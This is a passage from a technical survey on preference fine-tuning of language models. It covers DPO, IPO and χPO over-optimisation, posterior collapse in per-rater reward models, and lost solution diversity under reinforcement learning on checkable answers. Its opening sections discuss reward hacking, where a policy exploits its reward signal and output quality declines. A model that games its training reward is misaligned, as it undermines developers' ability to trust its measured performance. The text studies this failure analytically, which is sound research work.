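DPO changed how people saw reward hacking. In the discussion section of the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues asked how over-optimisation would show up in their method. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, is less careful. It warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect what the policy learns, then introduces DPO as an alternative that does not require modelling rewards explicitly, so a reader could easily conclude that removing the reward model removes the danger.

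An answer came within five months, in October 2023, when Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that near-certain preferences can cancel the KL penalty. If every rater prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can match this only with an infinite gap in reward. The ideal policy then never gives B, whatever the value of β. Raters can be unanimous even when the wider population is not. If 80% of people prefer A and a developer asks three of them, there is a 51% chance that all three pick A. If only one rater has judged the pair, the observed preference is always unanimous.

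Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same optimum as DPO, but the problem is less severe in practice. The reward model had seemed to be the source of the danger, but developers regularise it, so it never produces infinite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the resulting underfitting is crucial to keeping the policy near the reference model, and that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

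The proposed remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that raters prefer the model's answer, which can't exceed one, instead of the log-odds, which have no limit. The table shows how much each method multiplies the odds of A against B when A and B are the only two answers and appear equally often in the data, with a penalty weight of 0.1.

| Raters who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
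|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1 million | 20 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 100% | infinite | 148 |

The same penalty weight has different effects in the two methods, so the levels matter less than the shape. Under IPO, going from 99% to 100% changes little. The paper's experiments supporting IPO used only a few possible actions. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) soon argued that the KL penalty fails in IPO too, and reported that both methods could damage skills from earlier training that had little to do with the preference data.

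### Measuring over-optimisation again

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, a team that included two of DPO's inventors, repeated the over-optimisation study for direct methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, each with seven values of β. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

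Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model, much as it had with PPO. When β allowed a large departure, the models peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. Models trained with IPO declined less, and the largest declined little or not at all. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, though a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well.

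Engineers normally monitor the training loss and the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranks correctly, but neither had much relation to the quality of the summaries. Correcting for length, which DPO is known to exploit, changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

The cause must differ somewhat from the earlier one, because DPO never uses a reward model to score new text. In a small example from the paper, there are three possible answers and the data contain two comparisons. A beats B in one, and B beats A in the other. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. A model that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that puts almost all its probability on C, which no rater ever saw, and splits the rest equally between A and B. An explicit penalty would count samples of C against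 the model, but DPO's loss contains only the answers in the data, so nothing in it pulls the probability back.

The coffee drinkers would produce exactly these two contradictory comparisons. The density framing treats disagreement between raters as a mistake about where the data came from, but such disagreement can therefore also let a direct method drift towards answers outside the data. In a slightly larger test with a small recurrent network and a single comparison, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to sequences not in the data.

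Rafailov and colleagues write that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for direct methods, which seems to be the main reason the failure was easy to overlook. The term assumes a proxy score separate from the policy, but in DPO the two are the same network. The team found the decline by plotting an outside judge's verdicts against KL divergence, a procedure they took from the reinforcement learning literature. The older framing was thus a guide to what to look for, even though DPO's selling point was that it avoided reinforcement learning.

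### Is the KL penalty the wrong protection?

Theorists who study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset, went further. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that over-optimisation persists because the KL penalty is too weak a guard against errors in the reward, whether explicit or implicit. They propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which up to constants is the average ratio

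$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, which shrinks very large ratios. In the earlier example, the model moves 1% of its output onto a text that the reference model writes once in a billion times. Its KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, but the average ratio rises from 1 to about 100,000.

The comparisons come from the reference model's outputs, so they contain almost no information about texts that model rarely writes. Huang and colleagues prove that if a reward model is accurate on the reference model's outputs, its error on a new policy's outputs grows at most with the square root of the average ratio. Penalising this ratio therefore restrains training more where comparisons are scarce, a feature the Bayesian formula of 2022 lacks.

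χPO changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio z = π(x)/π₀(x), χPO uses z + log z. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, DPO's ideal policy can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as probable as it was before fine-tuning. Under χPO, the limit is roughly 11 times, up to a constant factor.

The paper illustrates the difference between DPO and χPO with four actions. A safe action has a reward of 0.5, and the reference model takes it half the time. Two rare actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other worthless, are indistinguishable in the data because neither appears there. The fourth action is also worthless. Suppose the reference model takes each rare action 5% of the time, and the fitted reward happens to swap their values. At β = 0.1, DPO's formula puts 94% of the probability on the worthless rare action and 6% on the safe one. χPO's formula puts 26% on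 the worthless rare action and 72% on the safe one. The true average reward is 0.30 for the reference model, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. A larger β would prevent DPO's failure here, but an appendix gives a harder case in which no value of β works well.

The example also reproduces a puzzling result that several groups had reported: DPO can lower the probability of both the answers raters chose and those they rejected. The safe action falls from 50% to 6%, although the data favour it, because the model extrapolates a higher reward to an action that is not in the data.

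Huang and colleagues then compared the methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. They measured win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row, which uses the usual settings, shows no significant difference. χPO's advantage is that it holds up better under bad settings, which matters when developers lack the resources to search for good ones. Part of that advantage arises because the same β constrains χPO more, and these were preliminary tests on one small model. "Mythos" therefore seems a little strong as a verdict on practice, since a well-chosen KL penalty did just as well here, though it is a fairer description of the theory.

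The guarantee for χPO also assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which means a single reward explains them all. A population of raters like the coffee drinkers violates this assumption, and a stronger penalty doesn't fix that. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer the same kind of guarantee once preferences can take any form.

### The question in 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide, still presents the KL penalty as a central tool for controlling optimisation. The signs of over-optimisation it lists include repeated text, sudden changes of language, stray special characters and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. A reader could spot any of these in a single output, but a model that had averaged its raters' conflicting preferences into answers none of them wanted would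 show none of these signs.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) attributes the misspecification to the network rather than the rater. It describes DPO as choosing, from the rewards the network can express, the one whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the network can express the true reward, these weights don't matter with enough data. If it can't, the trained model depends on which pairs the developer collected, even when every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model.

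By September 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* distinguished two reasons why a model trained on preferences might vary less than people do. One is error from limited data, limited networks and imperfect optimisation, which can shrink. The other is the gap between the objective's optimum and the distribution of human answers, which can remain even with unlimited data. The paper measures variety by the chance that two samples are identical. In the earlier case, where the rater's preferences matched the reference model exactly, that chance rises from 46% to 65% at β = 1 even without any error. This result depends on the reward, the reference model and the target, so the paper doesn't claim that real preference training has the same effect. It also leaves open how much of the narrowing in actual models comes from each source.

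## 2024 to 2026: posterior collapse in models of individual raters

Dumoulin and colleagues could separate the tastes of their two coffee drinkers only because they knew in advance that there were two groups. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoided this requirement by giving each rater a hidden variable, inferred from a few of that rater's choices. One reward model could then score the same text differently for different people. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this variable often ends up carrying no information. Researchers who study variational autoencoders, a type of neural network, already called this failure posterior collapse.

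### Where the term comes from

A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder reads a text x and produces a probability distribution, q(z|x), over a hidden variable z, which is a short list of numbers. The decoder receives numbers drawn from that distribution and tries to reproduce the text. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

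The average on the left is higher when z helps the decoder. The divergence on the right in effect penalizes passing any information to the decoder. It is zero only if the encoder's distribution equals the prior p(z), usually a standard bell curve that is the same for every text. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x).

In posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior for every text, so the decoder receives pure noise and learns to generate text without using it. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier reports of collapse by Bowman and colleagues (2016) and Chen and colleagues (2017), among others. It notes that collapse is more common with a strong decoder, such as one that predicts each word from all the words before it.

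Suppose half the texts in a collection are about football and half are about cooking, and z records which. Recording the topic adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. If the decoder is too weak to keep track of a topic, z may reduce the prediction loss by much more than that. A strong decoder infers the topic from the first few words without z, so z reduces its prediction loss by only 0.69 nats, and the total loss stays the same.

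More generally, the bound can't exceed log p(x), so if a decoder already matches the data without z, using z can't raise the bound on average. Any mismatch between the encoder's distribution over z and the posterior implied by the decoder lowers the bound. Setting z to noise is the easiest way to avoid this.

Training can also get stuck in posterior collapse when better solutions exist. He and colleagues trained a small autoencoder with a single hidden number on artificial sequences and tracked 500 of them. The decoder started to use the number early, but the encoder adapted more slowly and kept producing nearly the same distribution for every sequence, until the decoder stopped using it. When the researchers trained the encoder further before each decoder update, the model kept using the number.

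### A hidden variable for each rater

In variational preference learning, the encoder reads a handful of one rater's choices, at most eight in the language experiments. The reward model takes the decoder's place and predicts that rater's other choices:

$$P(A\succ B\mid z)=\sigma\big(r(A,z)-r(B,z)\big)$$

Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}[\log P(\text{choice}\mid z)]-w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

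where D_h is the set of comparisons from rater h and w is the weight of the penalty. The developer has to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not what groups of raters exist or who belongs to them.

Poddar and colleagues cite the density estimation paper for the problem of annotator misspecification. As in that paper, they tested their method on simulated raters. In a dataset called Pets, two kinds of rater agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. In data built from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities, each rater cares about only one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. The table shows how often reward models based on GPT-2 correctly predicted a choice.

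| Data | Single reward | With a hidden variable |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 95% | 100% |
| Pets, cats against dogs only | 63% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of rater | 50% | 75% |
| UltraFeedback, four kinds of rater | 53% | 61% |

The single reward does well on the first row because the raters agree about most pairs. A model that ignored its hidden variable would do about as well, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect the problem.

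The model clearly used the variable in the UltraFeedback experiments. When the researchers made the answers that the encoder read uninformative by flipping half of them, accuracy fell to the level of a single reward. But they had set w to zero for those runs, which switched off the penalty that pulls the encoder towards noise. The good results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when the penalty is on.

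### Replacing the variable with noise

Kim and Kim trained the same kind of model with small positive values of w, using versions of Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. To check whether the reward model was using z, they replaced it with random noise ε drawn from the prior and measured the change in the prediction:

$$\log P(\text{choice}\mid z)-\log P(\text{choice}\mid\varepsilon)$$

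If z carries useful information about the rater, the difference should be positive on average. In the collapsed runs it stayed close to zero throughout training. The encoder's output varied between raters at first, then drifted to the prior.

They also created an artificial opposite of each rater by reversing all of the rater's choices. In successful runs, the encoder assigned the opposite rater the negative of the original rater's mean and almost the same variance. In collapsed runs, it assigned both raters the same distribution.

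Kim and Kim suspect two causes of posterior collapse. Raters' choices are noisy and hard to compress into a few numbers, and the reward model already receives the full prompt and answer, so it can predict many choices without information about who made them.

Their remedy builds on the reversal test. They add a loss that is lowest when the two means point in opposite directions and the variances match:

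$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here μ is the mean, ℓ the logarithm of the variance, and η a small weight. An encoder that ignores the choices can't reduce this loss, because it treats a rater and one with the opposite choices alike. Kim and Kim also replace the bell curve with a more flexible distribution, designed to keep information that reverses with the choices separate from information that doesn't. Finally, they let z rescale the reward model's representation of the text.

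The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model with w set to 0.000003. A dimension of z counts as active if the encoder's mean for it varies noticeably between raters.

| Method | Two kinds of rater: accuracy | Active | Four kinds of rater: accuracy | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

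With four kinds of rater, the older method collapsed at every weight tested and the new one never did. With two kinds, the older method had an active variable but predicted no better than a single reward. Counting active dimensions tests only the encoder, whose variables can be active without affecting the reward model's output or improving its predictions. The new method's gain with two kinds was also only about one point. The hidden variable had less to add in this version of the data, where a single reward already scored 62.6%, compared with 50% in the original experiments. The raters must have agreed more often, or one kind must have been more common.

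The new loss doesn't always account for much of the method's improvement. When Kim and Kim removed it from the full method in a test with four kinds of rater, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model but by 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. Without the other two changes, the new loss left the larger model's variable completely inactive.

The penalty can't be the whole cause of the collapse either. With two kinds of rater, the older method collapsed at the smallest weight, 0.0000003, but had an active variable at ten times that weight. A weaker penalty should have made collapse less likely. Even at the larger weight, 100 nats of information about a rater would add a penalty of only 0.0003 to the objective, which is very small for a five-point gain in accuracy. The collapsed solution was probably not the best one available, and training got stuck there, much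 as it did in the small autoencoder that He and colleagues studied. Once the reward model no longer uses z, only the penalty still affects the encoder, and even a tiny penalty will eventually make the encoder's output match the prior.

### Looser uses of the word

Other researchers soon reported the same problem, on mixed evidence. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on comparisons spread over many devices, each with little data. They found that a base model with strong preferences leaves almost nothing for the hidden variable to capture, so they hid the base model's prediction half the time during training. Their evidence of collapse is a plot in which raters who want helpful answers overlap with raters who want harmless ones. But with ten devices and the smaller of their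 two base models, the supposedly collapsed version won 62% of comparisons on helpfulness, against 49% for the best single-reward method. Either the variable still carried some information or another part of the design helped.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports posterior collapse in simulated robot tasks. It describes an encoder that began to output "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation fails. This numerical error crashes training, so the reward model can't learn to ignore the encoder's variable, which is what posterior collapse means.

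The best evidence that such a variable can work for real people comes from *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which adopted the swap-guided loss. It used British and American respondents' answers to the World Values Survey, and predicted each person's remaining answers from the ones the encoder had read. Giving the model another respondent's variable lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, so the variable carried information about the individual. Training was still unreliable, since 6 of 15 runs in the search for good settings collapsed. Survey answers may also be easier to summarise than choices between two long texts.

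### Three meanings of collapse

Researchers now use "collapse" for at least three different things in fine-tuning. In the table, H is entropy, one possible measure of variety.

| Term | Condition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution collapse | π(x*) = 1, where x* has the highest reward | The ideal policy when training only maximises reward |
| Mode collapse | H(π after training) < H(π before training) | An observed loss of variety, whatever the cause |
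| Posterior collapse | q(z given D_h) = p(z) for every rater h | A hidden variable that says nothing about the rater |

Posterior collapse can occur without any loss of variety in the text. Suppose two equally large groups of raters have opposite tastes and the reward model ignores the hidden variable z. It will score most answers about equally, so KL-regularised reinforcement learning will produce a policy nearly as varied as the reference model, and all raters will get the same mixture of answers regardless of their tastes. Distribution collapse can also occur when z is fully informative. If the developer trains a separate policy for each rater with no KL penalty, each rater may get a single favourite answer every time.

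Ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning can't suffer posterior collapse, because it has no hidden variable. The Bayesian account describes this method as variational inference too, and its objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, has the same form as the objective for a model with a hidden variable z. The text x takes the place of z, the reward replaces log p(x|z), and the reference model is the prior. But the text is the output, and the reward function stays fixed while the policy trains, so there is no decoder that could learn to ignore x. The closest equivalent would be a policy that never moves from the reference model. Its outputs would stay as varied as the reference model's, and an engineer would notice the failure at once because the reward wouldn't rise.

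A personalised system can use both methods. Kim and Kim propose training a policy that takes z as an input, with a KL penalty towards the reference model. If the trained reward model's output does not depend on z, the optimal policy is the same for every rater, however well the later policy training goes.

The remedies also conflict. In theory, a developer who sees too little variety in the text should strengthen the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. One who faces posterior collapse would normally weaken the penalty on the hidden variable, because it pushes that variable towards noise. People had already blamed text-davinci-002's narrow answers on a method that OpenAI hadn't used, and calling three different failures "collapse" makes such mistakes easier.

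### A failure that came with its component

Posterior collapse passes the test of dates, since the framing came before the failure, but it does so trivially. No reward model could have an ignored hidden variable until the framing introduced one. The repetitive text of 2019, by contrast, was there for anyone to see, and people interpreted it in different ways.

The framing also came with a literature on how such components fail, but researchers can adopt a formalism without checking for its known failures. Kim and Kim took their count of active dimensions from a 2015 paper on autoencoders, and the problem had been familiar in work on autoencoders since 2016. Their report still appeared only in March 2026, about 19 months after variational preference learning was published in August 2024.

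Whether a result counts as a failure depends partly on what the model was designed to do. With four kinds of rater, the collapsed model predicted 57.1% of choices and an ordinary reward model predicted 57.4%, but for Kim and Kim only the collapsed model was broken, because the ordinary one was a baseline working as intended. A developer who wants a system to suit each rater has reason to be unhappy with both, but only the collapsed model has a variable that researchers can replace with noise to find out what went wrong.

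## 2025 to 2026: why reasoning models lose correct solutions

Developers need models of individual raters because people disagree about what makes a good answer. In mathematics and programming, they can often do without raters because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. By 2025 there was good evidence that this training can leave a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before, even as its scores rise.

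### Allowing many tries

The evidence comes from pass@k, a measure that researchers first used for code generation. They draw k answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one answer is right. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of tries and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average single-try accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 tries, though, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

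Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 tries. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Tests of programming and visual reasoning showed similar trends.

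A model given enough tries may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems each model solved. On one set of school-level problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain much of the result.

Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. They also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did clearly raise pass@k at every k they tested.

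They limited the conclusion to current methods and left open whether longer training could overtake the original model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. Even ordinary training does not always cause the loss. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged scores on seven mathematics tests that allowed between 8 and 64 tries. Training lowered a Llama model's average from 55.1% to 51.8% but raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 65.4% to 67.7%, though the Qwen model got worse on the two hardest tests.

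Yue and colleagues, who reported the loss, were working within the reinforcement learning framing and wanted to know whether reinforcement learning discovers new strategies in language models as it does in games such as Go. They credit an earlier observation of the loss, in one model on two tests, to the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, the algorithm most of these experiments use. Researchers who think in terms of distributions later set out to explain the loss.

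### What an average can't show

A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 50%, as does a model that solves each problem on half its tries. With ten tries per problem, the first still solves half of the problems, while the second solves 99.9% of them. Rating the correctness of each output separately and then averaging gives both models the same score, however many outputs are included. The training reward is also such an average, so it can rise while the model loses the ability to solve some problems.

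*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from another researcher's work on deployed systems in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

Pass@k is calculated from several outputs, but it doesn't measure how varied they are. A model that gives the same correct proof every time gets a perfect score at every k, even if it could once give five different proofs. Losing the ability to solve a problem and losing alternative solutions to it are therefore separate failures, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

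### One peak or many

The popular explanation for both failures is the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks illustrate the effect of direction with a target that has two separate peaks and a model that can only form a single bell curve. The curve with the lowest reverse KL typically covers only one peak, because reverse KL heavily penalises output in the gap between them. The curve with the lowest forward KL spreads over both peaks and the gap. People therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL, so it seems natural to expect it to settle on one solution.

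In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument and propose a remedy based on forward KL. They sample a group of answers, give each a target share that grows exponentially with its reward, and push the model's relative probabilities towards those shares. On hard optimisation problems, a score for solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%, and performance on mathematics improved by 2.0%. However, they replaced the forward KL with squared error for stability. Squared error is the same whichever distribution comes first, so the gains may well be real but can't show that the direction of the KL matters.

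*The Choice of Divergence* provides a better test. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using different penalties. They tested it on the same kind of query (Bird), on queries from other domains (Spider), and on mathematics problems, which were not part of this training. The last column averages six mathematics tests, with several tries each.

| Training | Bird, one try | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, 16 tries | Mathematics |
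|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| No penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On Bird, the task the model was trained for, the forward and reverse KL penalties did equally well with 16 tries, and both beat training with no penalty. If reverse KL made a model settle on one solution, it should have done worse than forward KL there. Forward KL was better only on the other two tests, where the problem looks more like forgetting.

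Li and colleagues applied the forward penalty only to problems that the original model already solved reliably, and computed it from that model's own correct answers. Minimising forward KL on those answers amounts to ordinary supervised training on them, so the model kept training on problems it could already solve. They call this a "rehearsal mechanism". The experiment is good evidence for rehearsal but weaker evidence for the two-peaks explanation.

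### When the target is already narrow

The bell curve misses a peak because it can't form two. A language model can assign probabilities far more flexibly, and with a flexible enough model either direction of KL reaches zero at the same place, the target itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, therefore ask what the target looks like. From the formula for the ideal policy, the ratio between any two outputs is

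$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the reference model gives two outputs equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, perfect training would make the better one e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other, which effectively eliminates the slightly worse answer. This factor matters a little less for long texts, because the probabilities of two 1,000-token solutions under the reference model can easily differ by as much, with an average difference of only 0.1 nats per token.

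When answers can be checked, all correct outputs usually get the same reward. The ideal policy then keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the reference model at any β, as in the worked example of the Bayesian target. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rarer correct method more likely relative to a more common one.

When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β decides which output wins. In one of their examples, the common peak has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the rare peak has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely in the target when

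$$\beta=\frac{1-0.75}{5.95-4.05}\approx 0.132$$

| β | Rare peak's probability, relative to the common peak's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 10 billion |

The peaks are within a factor of two of each other only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. A developer who picked β for other reasons would probably miss that range. In their simulation, the trained policy switched its preference between β values of 0.15 and 0.10, as the formula predicts.

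Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one changes the target to

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again preserve the reference model's ratios. With two equally familiar answers whose rewards are 1 and 0.9, and β at 0.001, the better answer is about 200 times as likely as the other. That is a narrow target, but it is nothing like 10⁴³, and a few hundred samples would probably still include the second answer. So the direction of the penalty matters more than the first version of the paper suggested when it said that mode coverage depends "primarily on other factors". The abstract of the final version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), is more careful. It says that the penalty shapes the target and also determines which divergence training minimises.

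The proposed fix changes the rewards. Among the sampled answers that score above some threshold, the method picks as an anchor, z, the one most probable under the reference model. Every good answer y then gets the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_0(z)-\log\pi_0(y)\big)$$

Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy cancels π₀(y), so all good answers become equally likely. In the two-peak example with β at 0.1 and both peaks above the threshold, the common peak keeps its reward of 0.75 and the rare peak's reward becomes 0.94.

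In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward for writing either 1 or 2. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. With the new rewards, many runs gave both numbers about equally often.

This test supports the fix better than it supports the theory. With equal rewards, the target keeps the original proportions of 1s and 2s, so a run that ended with only 2s had moved away from the target. The training process must have caused at least part of the collapse.

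The other results were positive but mixed. On creative questions, the new rewards slightly increased the number of distinct kinds of answer but not the diversity of meaning. In one drug-discovery task, they raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but a measure of how many structurally different groups these molecules covered fell from 67 to 59. Making all good texts equally likely is also risky, because for most mathematics problems far more strange and rambling texts than sensible ones end in the right answer, and only the reference model's probabilities favour the sensible ones. The method can only reward texts the model samples, which probably limits the damage.

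### The optimum solves more problems

A narrow target can explain lost alternatives, but it can't explain lost problems. If the reference model solves a training problem with probability p, the ideal policy solves it with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

which is always higher than p. A problem that the reference model solves on 2% of tries becomes one that the ideal policy solves on 99.8% of tries at β = 0.1. With no penalty, every optimal policy solves every training problem it is able to solve at all. Pass@k on those problems should therefore rise at every k, and when it falls, training has failed to reach the optimum.

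One possible cause is how the algorithm samples answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) draws several answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Yue and colleagues used groups of eight in their comparison of algorithms. At that size, a problem that the model solves on 1% of tries produces no correct answer 92% of the time. Updates for easier problems still change the same network, and may well destroy the rare solution before training can strengthen it. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, which fits this account, but the original model still scored higher.

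The trained models' answers had also become less random, but that was only part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the original's.

### Collapse on the way

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* puts the blame on how probabilities change during training. Suppose a model has one adjustable number for each possible outcome and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no penalty. The paper proves that for any two outcomes i and j

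$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where aᵢ, the advantage, is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. The probability multiplies the advantage, so common outcomes gain faster than rare ones even when their rewards are equal. The earlier comparison of early stopping with the Bayesian target used the same model. Of two equally good answers that began at 30% and 10%, the rarer had fallen to 4% by the time only 1% of answers were wrong.

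The paper concludes that complete collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal. In this model, that is true unless the right answers start out equally common, but the collapse keeps slowing down. As the wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages of both right answers approach zero, so the ratio between them grows ever more slowly without ever stopping. In the same example, the rarer right answer would still make up about 1.3% of all answers when only 0.1% were wrong. A real training run might well end before the rarer answer vanished, although sampling noise could eliminate it sooner. The equation also leaves out a KL penalty, which would pull the ratio back.

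The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's share of the group. If six of eight samples give one right answer and two give another, their rewards become 1.33 and 4, and the two answers get equal total weight. In theory, training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The remedy cut the distance from that distribution by a factor of about nine on a small grid with four equally good regions, but by only about 30% on a four-dimensional grid. It also has to recognise when two outputs are the same outcome. If it compares final answers, a mathematics problem with one right answer has only one good outcome, and the remedy can't protect different ways of reaching it.

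*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers what happens when the network can't represent the target. Dymetman, who helped develop distribution matching, treats the "filtered model" as the ideal. This is the reference model restricted to correct outputs. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning approaches the filtered model as β shrinks. But a small β also makes correctness count for far more than closeness to the reference model. If the network can't produce the whole range of correct outputs, the best policy it can reach may repeat just a few of them.

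The paper shows this in a very small model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last match. Each new token depends only on the one before it, so the model can't reliably match the first token when the middle one can be anything. Repeating a single token avoids this problem. At β = 0.2, 000, 111 and 222 made up 97% of the output, and at β = 0.1, 000 alone made up 97%. The other six of the nine correct sequences account for about 49% of the filtered model's output.

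This is a more realistic version of the bell curve's problem, so the popular explanation does hold when the network is limited enough. Minimizing forward KL from the filtered model instead made the same network cover the correct sequences much better, but only 39% of its output was correct, compared with 35% before training. Few developers would choose that model. A less extreme divergence might give a better compromise.

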